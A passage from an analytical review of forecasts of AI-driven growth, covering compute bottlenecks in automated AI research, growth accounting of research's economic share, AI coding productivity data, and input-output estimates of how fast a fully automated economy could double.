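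His best guess is a sigma between 0.83 and 1. A bottleneck in that range would slow an acceleration mostly in its later stages. With 100 times the labour, a sigma of 0.83 gives 6 times the research input, compared with 10 times for a sigma of 1. With 10,000 times the labour, it gives 15 times the input, compared with 100. Allowing for compute bottlenecks, he estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. At the early-2025 growth rates of training compute and training algorithms, a gain that large would have taken more than four years.

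A sigma of 1 would remove the ceiling but might not be enough for acceleration. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, and they use that share as its weight. If compute is fixed, only a third of the return to research counts. Their growth figures for OpenAI imply a return of about 0.96 before this correction and 0.32 after it, far below the 1 that acceleration requires. Even if algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, the corrected return is only about 0.67, and it would pass 1 only if compute's weight were about half or less.

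Davidson, by contrast, thinks returns would be comfortably high enough at a sigma of 1. Ho and Whitfill's calculation could be too pessimistic, since it treats better AI as more researchers and ignores any extra benefit from greater intelligence. It also leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so counting it would raise the estimated return.

### Smaller and more efficient experiments

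Davidson also points out that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability.

Better algorithms don't help if only near-frontier experiments are useful. They raise the efficiency of experiments and of the largest training runs in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments a developer can run stays the same. Researchers would have to learn more from small tests. If a test at one-thousandth of full size is informative enough, a developer can run a thousand of them with the compute for one full-size run. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, even a large one-time gain of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale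 results from small experiments.

Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI compute. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a good argument against a sigma near zero, though it is weaker if the growth of training runs caused much of the progress.

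Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that it was. They took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and swapped its components one at a time for older alternatives. Most of the newer components each made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the newer components and the switch to the Transformer from an earlier design, the LSTM, made training only about eight times as efficient at this scale.

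The team then trained both designs at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The Transformer needed about one-eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and about one twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. If that trend continues up to the compute used for notable models in 2023, switching to an early Transformer made training 352 times more efficient. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data made it another 3.7 times more efficient. Measured in doublings, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. (The figure of nearly 7,000 that Tadepalli cites comes from an earlier version of the study.) For very small training runs, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

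If algorithms keep improving in this way, a developer with a fixed stock of chips would gain much less from new algorithms. It would also have trouble finding them, because a method that is valuable at large scale can look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the 2023 figures from much smaller models, and their study leaves out reasoning models and other later advances. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier analysis of past models by Anson Ho and colleagues, found that changes in how models scale had contributed negligibly to progress. But models also grew larger over time, so the effects of date and size are hard to separate in historical data. The controlled experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are better evidence on this point, despite their small scale.

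Past progress might still be a poor guide to research on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large training runs, but suggest that developers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected more compute each year. With a fixed stock, they would have more reason to look for methods that get the most out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Kaplan's report that algorithms have dominated recent progress gives some support to this more optimistic view, but Anthropic found those algorithms while it had a large and growing supply of chips.

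### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have got most of what they can from the existing data and should run experiments instead. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many useful innovations each finds. They would also test how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. Only a few companies could run the largest tests, since each needs as much compute as training a leading model.

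Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI developers randomly vary the labour and compute that research teams receive. Using AI agents in place of human researchers would make such a trial cheaper. Asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still. Their answers could reveal a sigma near zero, since doubling only the researchers would then achieve almost nothing. But they couldn't distinguish a sigma of 0.7 from 1, because no manager can tell a 38 percent improvement from a 41 percent one. To distinguish those values, a trial would need to change labour at least tenfold, and preferably a hundredfold.

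A METR study suggests that running more copies of the same AI is a poor substitute for more human researchers, even before chips for experiments run short. Cunningham and colleagues describe the study, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The agents' progress curve comes from a single run, and better models might get further.

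Better company data would help too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company divides its compute. If several developers published these figures regularly, economists could repeat Whitfill and Wu's calculation without assuming a constant ratio between research and training compute.

According to Lorica, METR's investigation at Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes, however, that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The supply of AI chips has also been growing quickly, so the investigation didn't test research on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so the leading developers can expand for a few more years by taking a larger share of it. After that, their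 growth will depend much more directly on how fast the world can make chips.

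## Research or broad automation as the source of economic gain

Several leaders of AI companies expect research to be the most valuable use of AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind talks about curing all diseases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI's effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else". Erdil and Barnett disagree in their Epoch AI essay, arguing that most of the value will come from broad automation, meaning the use of AI for ordinary work across the whole economy.

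They accept that a technology that automated all research and did nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they argue that the same technology would be worth more in other work. They say research has accounted for a small part of past growth. They also say much of its benefit goes to people who didn't pay for it, which gives companies less reason to buy AI for research than for other work. They add that an AI that could do a researcher's whole job could also do most other jobs. They expect AI research, the field most likely to speed itself up, to run short of compute.

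### What growth accounting credits to research

Growth accounting divides the growth of output among its causes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics divides growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, into three parts. The largest is usually capital deepening, which means more or better equipment, buildings and software for each hour worked. For example, a warehouse might buy forklifts so that each worker can move more boxes. A smaller part comes from changes in the make-up of the workforce, such as more education. The rest is growth in total factor productivity, which includes new technology, better management and economies of scale.

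Statisticians calculate capital's contribution to productivity growth by multiplying the growth of capital per hour by capital's share of total costs. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), capital per hour grew 2.5 percent a year from 1987 to 2025 and contributed 0.9 percentage points to productivity growth, which implies a cost share of a little over a third.

Erdil and Barnett use slightly older figures. From 1988 to 2022, US labour productivity grew about 1.9 percent a year. Capital deepening accounted for around half of that growth and total factor productivity for 0.8 percentage points. The Bureau attributes 0.2 of those 0.8 points to research funded by private firms. For public research, Erdil and Barnett use an estimate from *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) that government-funded research explains about a quarter of total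 factor productivity growth in American business since the Second World War, which adds another 0.2 points. Together, private and public research account for 0.4 points, or about a fifth of labour productivity growth.

The private figure depends heavily on an assumed rate of return. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012), statisticians take the yearly increase in the stock of research, multiply it by a return of 30 percent and divide by the previous year's output. If the stock grows by an amount equal to 0.7 percent of output, research contributes about 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth. The 30 percent comes from many studies of industries, firms and projects. The evidence on public research was much thinner, and the statisticians used a return of 10 percent for it. Fieldhouse and Mertens now put the return on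 non-defence government research at 140 to 210 percent.

### How much the accounts leave out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' 0.2 points cover only spillovers, the benefits to firms other than the one that paid for the research. In *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector Total*, the Bureau tells users to add the direct benefits to get the full effect. Those come to about 0.1 points a year, which the 2026 accounts count under capital deepening because they treat research as capital. In a December 2025 revision, Fieldhouse and Mertens lowered their estimate for public research from a quarter of total factor productivity growth to a fifth. With both changes, research supplies roughly 0.5 of the 2.0 points of yearly productivity growth between 1987 and 2024. This raises its share from a fifth to a quarter, a difference within the rounding of the figures.

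The method itself causes a more serious undercount. When a company buys a machine that research has improved, growth accounting credits the gain to capital, as the Bureau acknowledged in a 2012 note. Computers and other information equipment contributed 0.3 points a year through capital deepening. Crediting all of that to research would raise its share to about 40 percent, although companies still had to pay for the equipment.

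Jones and Tonetti (2026), in preliminary work, find that better capital was the main source of growth in total factor productivity. On individual tasks, capital's productivity rose at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Some of this improvement came from laboratories and some from manufacturers learning on the job, but the accounts don't show how much came from each.

Erdil and Barnett concede that the data may understate research's contribution. But they doubt that research explains most growth in total factor productivity, because productivity differs between places and periods for many other reasons, including management and the spread of existing knowledge. They also consider the extreme case in which research causes all of this growth, as a 2020 study by Bloom and colleagues assumes. Even under this assumption, the study's estimates imply that 1 percent more research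 spending raises output by about 0.3 percent. A 1 percent increase in labour raises output by 0.6 percent.

Another of their checks is weaker. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, and this five-to-one ratio matches the ratio of their contributions to growth. But companies invest for their own profit, so the ratio doesn't measure how much research is worth to everyone else. It does support the narrower claim that AI companies will earn more from ordinary work than from research.

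### If research labour becomes abundant

Past shares reflect a time when researchers were scarce. If AI multiplied research labour a thousandfold, research could dominate growth despite its low elasticity. Erdil and Barnett answer that the same AI labour could do other work, and that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Enough AI labour to multiply research labour a thousandfold would therefore multiply labour in general about fiftyfold.

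The table compares the two uses, research and ordinary work, with the stock of machines and buildings held fixed. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity for research at 0.12, about a fifth of the elasticity for labour. The table also uses an alternative research elasticity of 0.3, from Bloom and colleagues. For ordinary work, the result depends on sigma, which here measures how easily labour can replace machines. The lower value of sigma is 0.7, an estimate for manufacturing that Erdil and Barnett also apply to AI research.

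| Use of the AI labour | Assumption | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Elasticity of 0.12 | 2.3 |
| Research | Elasticity of 0.3 | 8 |
| Ordinary work | Sigma of 1 | 10.5 |
| Ordinary work | Sigma of 0.7 | 4.8 |

Ordinary work produces the larger economic gain unless research has the higher elasticity and labour is a poor replacement for machines. The numbers are rough because the elasticities describe much smaller changes and research can take years to produce economic gains. The comparison also assumes that AI can do all ordinary work, including physical work. Without capable robots, far less of the AI labour could be used productively.

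An economy could automate both production and research. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review the economic models in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research would make growth accelerate. Erdil and Barnett expect some acceleration even without much formal research, because a larger economy would reinvest more and learn more by doing. They think growth could reach ten times today's rate or higher.

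### Which jobs AI would automate first

Research would still come first if AI learned to do it years before it learned to do other jobs. Erdil and Barnett predict the reverse, and they use medical scientists to show why. O*NET, an American occupational survey, lists 14 tasks for the profession. They judged that six of these, including writing journal articles and applying for grants, need only abstract reasoning (linguistic, logical or mathematical ability). Of the five most important tasks, only standardising drug doses and procedures qualified. The other four were handling toxic materials safely, evaluating the effects of drugs and microorganisms, planning and directing studies, and preparing and analysing tissue samples.

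They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it also classed much of the work as needing either physical presence or complex computer use. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have automated a large share of more routine jobs, such as those of shop workers, estate agents and IT staff.

The argument conflates physical work, such as preparing a tissue sample, with work that takes judgement and weeks of follow-through, such as planning a study. A system without a body could do most of the second kind, and the rapid growth in METR's time horizons suggests that the need for judgement and follow-through is becoming less of an obstacle. Medical science is also a poor guide to AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers.

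Events in 2026 fit the predicted order badly. AI systems settled several long-open problems in mathematics and took over a growing share of Anthropic's research and development. AI advanced further in this work than in shops and estate agencies. But Erdil and Barnett had classed proving theorems as abstract reasoning, the kind of work they thought reasoning models were most likely to automate soon. Their prediction about timing also concerns the full automation of research, which hasn't happened.

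In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. When they first tested whether frontier agents can do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. So the order looks wrong for mathematics and much of AI research, but it remains plausible for laboratory science and any research whose results are hard to check.

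Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, gives another reason why automated AI research might not quickly lead to AI that can do everything else. Models become good at what they can practise. The internet holds vast amounts of code itself, but for most other jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist, so AI companies would have to deploy their models in real businesses to collect it.

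Automated researchers might invent a system that learns on the job, as people do, but Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning method from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test them on. He admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess. If he is right, broad automation would be both a source and a result of AI progress.

### From more code to more software

Software is the best place to see how gains in one kind of work reach final output, because AI has advanced furthest there and each stage of production leaves a record. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, when the tools could not have affected them as much.

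The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while an interactive agent writes and edits code under the developer's supervision. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for colleagues to review changes and merge them into the project.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
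| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Releases to users | 10% | 20% |

With all the tools counted together, including agents that work unsupervised, commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work remaining at each stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort. The autocomplete results fit an elasticity of substitution (sigma) of about 0.25 between these two inputs, which means extra code is a very poor replacement for the work of reviewing it. With that value and their estimate of how much each stage depends on the one before, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9 percent if AI helped with nothing else.

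Agents increased the number of files, commits and pull requests by much more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code, because they also help at later stages. The figures for agents come from 2025, and one agent's effect rose sharply when a stronger AI model was released late that year, so current tools may well do more.

Releasing more software doesn't necessarily mean that people use more of it. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. Yet each month's new apps still received roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 percent. The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more attention to give them. These figures leave out software that companies build for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

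The results pose a problem for both sides, because they suggest that automating part of research, or part of an ordinary job, would bring modest gains until AI could do the rest. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer blames workflows that companies designed before AI, and advises companies to form smaller teams and move people to the stages where work piles up.

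Kapoor and colleagues make a similar argument about society as a whole. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, new medicines will still spend years in clinical trials. They treat such delays as problems to work on, and ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing and how regulators could change their procedures.

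Their essay sets out a research programme and doesn't measure how long these changes take. Companies built around AI from the start might also avoid much of the delay, since they would have no old workflows to replace. Reed thinks this is one reason AI developers may enter other industries themselves instead of waiting for customers to adapt. That could work quickly in software or legal advice, but in manufacturing or construction a new company would also need plant and machinery, and its growth would depend on how fast these could be built.

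## How fast automated factories could build more factories

Most machines today need someone to run them. A construction company that buys a second excavator has to find a second driver, and a country can build excavators much faster than it can raise and train drivers. Once everyone has enough equipment, more equipment adds little. If robots could drive the excavators, run the factories and build more robots, an economy could manufacture workers as well as equipment. It could then use its output to build machines that produce still more output, a process called the industrial feedback loop.

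Trammell and Korinek describe the change with a simple equation for an economy in which machines can do any work that people do:

output = A × machines + B × workers

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The workforce hardly grows, so as machines multiply, they eventually produce nearly everything. Suppose the economy reinvests a share s of its output and a share d of its machines wears out each year. The stock of machines then eventually grows at a rate of s × A − d. With invented values of 0.8 for A, 0.5 for s and 0.1 for d, the stock grows by 30 percent a year without any new technology. When machines still need workers, lasting growth depends on technology that makes each worker more productive. In developed countries, that technology has improved by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

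If A stays the same, growth is fast but doesn't accelerate. It accelerates only if machines get better at building machines. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds strong support for expecting acceleration, but the support isn't conclusive because other bottlenecks, which automation wouldn't remove, may also have shaped past growth.

### From directed workers to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide the process into three stages. They call their paper a rough research note.

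In the first stage, AI directs human workers. People might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them work and advise them in real time. AI would also redesign factory processes and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They estimate that bringing workers closer to the standard of the best would double output, running organisations better would triple it, and moving office workers whose jobs AI has taken over into manual work would double it again. Together these gains would multiply output by 12, which they round down to ten.

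The first factor comes from studies in which the best manual workers produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker in the same company. The second comes from differences between companies, and it may overlap with the first, since productive companies often employ better workers. The third is an overestimate, because twice as many workers sharing the same machines would produce less than twice as much.

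In the second stage, robots and other machines gradually take over the physical work, including the work of making more robots. A network of factories can share this work, with some making parts for the machines that make parts for others, so no single robot has to copy itself. The third and by far the most speculative stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things. Small objects are faster to build than large ones, much as bacteria multiply faster than animals.

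The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar used two rough methods to estimate that, with current physical technology and plenty of AI labour, robots could double their own numbers in about a year. They assumed that humanoid robots would build factories from scratch without human help. In practice, doubling could be faster because people would help and companies could convert existing factories. But the estimate is loose, and their appendix ends by suggesting "a few years". The appendix also gives manufacturing figures of $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion, which must be trillions, but this error doesn't affect the result because only the ratio between the figures matters.

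Doublings would then get faster as robots became cheaper to make. From cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the following three would take three months each. They calculate that a doubling could eventually take anywhere from a few days to less than a second, a range too wide to be of much use in predicting the final speed.

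### The fastest rate at which an economy can grow

Robots are only part of what has to double. A robot factory needs steel, a steelworks needs electricity and machinery, and a power station needs concrete. Input-output tables record these links by listing what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was right to within a couple of percentage points.

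The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything. A hypothetical economy with two industries illustrates his method. Each machine in the steel industry makes 10 tonnes of steel a year, and each machine in the machine-building industry uses 5 tonnes of steel a year to make one new machine. Robots count as machines, no machine needs a human operator, and 10 percent of all machines wear out each year.

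Suppose the economy has 150 machines. If 50 of them make steel, they produce 500 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the other 100 to build 100 new machines. Fifteen machines wear out, so the stock grows by 85, or 57 percent. Any other split would leave some steel unused or some machine-builders idle, so the maximum reinvestment growth rate is 0.57 a year. If new machines start work as soon as they are ready, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by that rate, or about 1.2 years.

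The same calculation works for hundreds of industries:

x = Ux + Wx + gKx

The list x contains the output of every industry. For each unit of output, table U gives what industries use up, W gives what they need to replace worn-out equipment, and K gives the equipment and buildings they require. A computer then finds the single growth rate g at which all the industries can expand together.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, applied this method to the American economy in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used 2017 tables covering 398 industries, official figures for equipment and depreciation, and Census Bureau surveys of how intensively factories operate. He assumed that robots and AI replaced the workers in every industry and that production methods otherwise stayed the same.

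With free labour and current operating hours, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year. If factories ran around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, it would be 0.85. Including the cost of robots and computing lowers this to 0.788, which is Binder's central rate. At that rate, the economy would double in about ten and a half months. He found similar rates for other rich countries. He had no reliable data for China but expects a somewhat faster rate there, because its industry uses more labour relative to equipment.

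In an economy growing this fast, machinery would rise from 1 percent of output today to 17 percent, and construction from 5 to 20 percent. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4 percent and data centres for 0.5 percent.

These last two shares are small because Binder expects automated labour to be cheap. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000. If it worked day and night in place of labour costing $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. For computing, he uses an estimate of the human brain's processing power, which implies that one $425,000 server installation could replace about 130 workers.

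Both assumptions could be far off. Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, though mass production should make them cheaper, and plausible estimates of the brain's processing power differ by a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost ten times as much, then by Binder's own figures the growth rate falls by two-fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises to 18 months. The economy would still grow far faster than any has before, but the reduction is large enough to contradict Binder's claim in a shorter essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), that a tenfold cost increase wouldn't affect growth significantly.

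### Delays, resources and consumption

The table shows how Binder's estimate falls as he adds other costs. He expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the two columns.

| Allowance added | Wartime hours: yearly rate (doubling time) | No downtime at all: yearly rate (doubling time) |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 0.85 (10 months) | 1.38 (6 months) |
| Robots and computing | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
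| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 (12 months) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 (14 months) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| Consumption | 0.32 (26 months) | 0.57 (15 months) |

Delays matter because materials in a half-finished factory produce nothing, and the rest of the economy could double in the meantime. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Binder counts half of the construction time as the average delay, since builders install some of the materials just before they finish. At ordinary construction speeds, with about five weeks to deliver and install equipment, delays would reduce his central rate from 0.79 to between 0.59 and 0.66. These figures use an average delay, though, and chip factories may be much slower than average.

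Metals slow growth very little. As miners turn to poorer ores, Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne, and iron mining about 1.5 times as much. Together these changes lower the growth rate by about 0.02.

Energy has a much larger effect. Building four times today's stock of capital would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy ran entirely on electricity, Binder's central rate would fall to 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, before counting construction delays. He accepts that four hours of storage isn't enough, so the solar figure is optimistic. The table's allowance for mining and energy is much smaller than this, so an economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly than the table suggests.

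Trammell and Korinek show why natural resources could eventually matter more. If land and other fixed resources earn 5 percent of income, adding machines without improving technology brings diminishing returns and growth eventually stops, so Binder's yearly doublings couldn't continue indefinitely with today's technology. With improving technology, a fully automated economy would grow steadily at about 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times today. If technology improved by 1 percent a year, output would grow by about 20 percent a year and double roughly every three and a half years. A hard limit on energy is a long way off, since people use less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface.

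Consumption slows growth more than any of the other allowances in the table. Binder estimates that it lowers the growth rate by 40 to 45 percent, using a standard economic model in which people weigh consuming now against having more later. But competition could push countries to invest more. If two countries start at the same size with a maximum growth rate of 0.8, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will produce more than twice as much as the second after two years.

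All these estimates use the production methods of 2017, which suit an economy with expensive labour. In the third part of the series, Binder lets the methods change without adding new technology. Companies no longer need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They can buy cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. They can also return to older methods that use more workers and less equipment. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as today's could.

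Binder's central estimate with these changes is a rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. This assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delays and that companies build as fast as the fastest builders do today. It doesn't allow for consumption, and he didn't recalculate the effect of resource depletion. He is more cautious than Davidson and Hadshar about better management, assuming AI could close only about a third of the productivity gap between factories. He is most confident in the savings from removing offices and other things that only human workers need. With short construction delays, these savings alone raise the rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

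### Why the first doubling takes several years

The economy can't start growing at its maximum rate, because most of its capacity isn't used to build machines. Suppose 120 of the 150 machines in the invented economy make consumer goods that people don't want to give up. The other 30 produce 20 new machines a year, but 15 of those replace machines that wear out, so the total stock grows by only 5 in the first year. Growth speeds up if every additional machine is used to make steel and more machines. The stock then takes about five years to double, two more to double again and another year and a half to double a third time.

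In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this transition for 71 industries. Consumption starts at today's level and never falls below it, while a planner directs investment to make the economy grow as fast as possible. Converting existing buildings and equipment, worth about $50 trillion, to other uses speeds up the transition by a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and much of the rest is housing.

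Binder measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and utilities are the slowest essential sector to expand. The table shows the years until utilities output doubles, with the years until it quadruples in brackets. Factories run around the clock, and the delay is the time before new equipment or buildings become productive.

| Share of output reinvested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
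|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 (4.5) | 4.3 (6.6) | 5.8 (8.4) |
| 30% | 3.8 (6.6) | 5.3 (8.5) | 6.7 (more than 10) |

If the economy reinvests only 20 percent, close to the current American share, the first doubling takes just under six years even without delays. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent brings no further gain, because the industries that make machines and buildings can't expand any faster.

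A simpler calculation shows that the process could start with little money. Suppose investors build a separate, fully automated group of industries that reinvests everything it produces. Total output doubles in about five years if they put in 13 percent of national output each year, roughly what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1 percent. The smaller investment adds only seven years because most of the growth comes from the automated industries' own reinvestment.

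These models count time from the point when AI and robots can do all the necessary work and investors are ready to act on it. Binder acknowledges that early construction might be slower while builders learn to use the new methods, but the economy might have begun shifting towards automation before that point.

Markets might not direct investment as Binder's planner does, either. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Caballero (2026) models an economy that could settle at a low or a high level of AI capital. When investors price AI companies rationally, the economy stays at the low level. Only a temporary boom, sustained by optimistic beliefs, can move it to the high level, where it can remain even after valuations fall. Caballero doesn't model full automation, but his result is a reason to doubt that money would arrive on Binder's schedule.

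### Stubborn tasks, regulation and demand

Some tasks may resist automation. Binder replies that the people freed from other work could do them. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needed more workers. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. This assumes that most people can do those tasks. If the tasks need rare skills, production would run short of workers much sooner. Trammell and Korinek point out that a skill other workers can't acquire limits growth in the same way as a fixed supply of land.

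In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) give much more weight to the tasks not yet automated, because the scarcest task limits output in their model. They measured past automation with help from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and projected it forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

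Jones and Tonetti agree with Binder that growth explodes once machines can do everything. But Binder thinks AGI would learn nearly all of the last tasks at about the same time, whereas Jones and Tonetti expect automation to spread gradually, as it has in the past. Recent AI progress has been faster than that pattern suggests, but mostly in work done on a computer. Binder's calculation depends most on tasks in construction, machining and assembly, many of which robots still do badly.

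Governments could also slow or forbid automation. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* summarises Binder's view as roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. His results support something close to this if regulation only slows construction. If buildings are delayed by an average of two years, which would mean four-year construction projects, his central growth rate falls to 0.49 per year and the economy still doubles in about 17 months. His results don't cover rules that keep robots out of mines or building sites, or that deny them land and electricity.

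For those cases, Binder relies on competition. If one American state banned robot factories, companies would build them in another, and if one country held back, a rival could gain an enormous industrial lead. A two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. This is good reason to think a worldwide ban would be hard to maintain, but it doesn't show that any particular country would allow rapid construction. Local opposition could add years to the first doubling, when the automated industries are still small.

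Another objection is that nobody would buy so much output. In the early years, the main buyers would be companies building more factories, but eventually someone would have to want what the factories make. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which leaves room for at least three doublings. Beyond that, growth would depend on new kinds of goods, or on governments that wanted more weapons and industrial capacity than their rivals.

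People also need money to buy things. Trammell and Korinek find that workers' share of income would fall towards zero in a fully automated economy, although wages could rise or fall. Unless workers owned part of the machinery or governments redistributed income, most buying power would belong to owners of capital and states. The owners might save much of their income, which would support further investment. A shortage of buyers is therefore unlikely to prevent the first few doublings, but it could well limit later ones.

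### Why economists forecast much smaller gains

Most economic forecasts predict much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti cite two estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth in total factor productivity over the next decade. Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in economics, puts it below 0.1 percentage points, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put it at 0.7. Even at the higher rate, AI's contribution would take generations to double output.

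These forecasts answer a different question from Binder's. Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on the economy over ten years, and Binder criticises him for assuming that AI's abilities will stay roughly where they were in 2023. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also concentrates on effects that economists can already measure. Binder asks what would happen once machines could do all the work of production. He measures physical output instead of GDP because the prices of manufactured goods would collapse if machines could make almost anything, so physical production could double without GDP doubling.

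The two groups differ on whether they assume full automation. If production still needs people, the economy can't grow much faster than their numbers and productivity allow, and forecasts of modest gains are reasonable. If machines can replace people completely, even Binder's slower cases imply growth many times faster than today's. He accepts that economists may be right to expect slow growth, but says this would be "a claim about technology rather than economics".

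The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts that AI will accelerate growth, but by orders of magnitude less than the most optimistic forecasts. It disputes the theory behind those forecasts, in which a growing economy produces more ideas and the ideas speed up growth. This objection counts against ever-faster growth but has less force against Binder's yearly doubling, which requires no new ideas once the robots exist.

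A forum post sharing Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder for Forethought's podcast includes the objection that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. The objection is fair, because input-output tables show how quickly industries could expand if robots could staff them, but not when robots will be able to. The tables also average over the products within each industry. For example, Binder's tables put leading AI chips, which only a few factories in the world can make, in the same broad sector as other semiconductors.

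## Chip factories

Whether leading AI chips would hold back Binder's industrial expansion depends on the chips' supply chain. It has several steps, each run by only a few companies, and the scarcest step limits output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the main shortage was in packaging until early 2025 and has been in memory since then. Epoch expects the processors themselves to become a more serious constraint over the next few years.

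### From design to data centre

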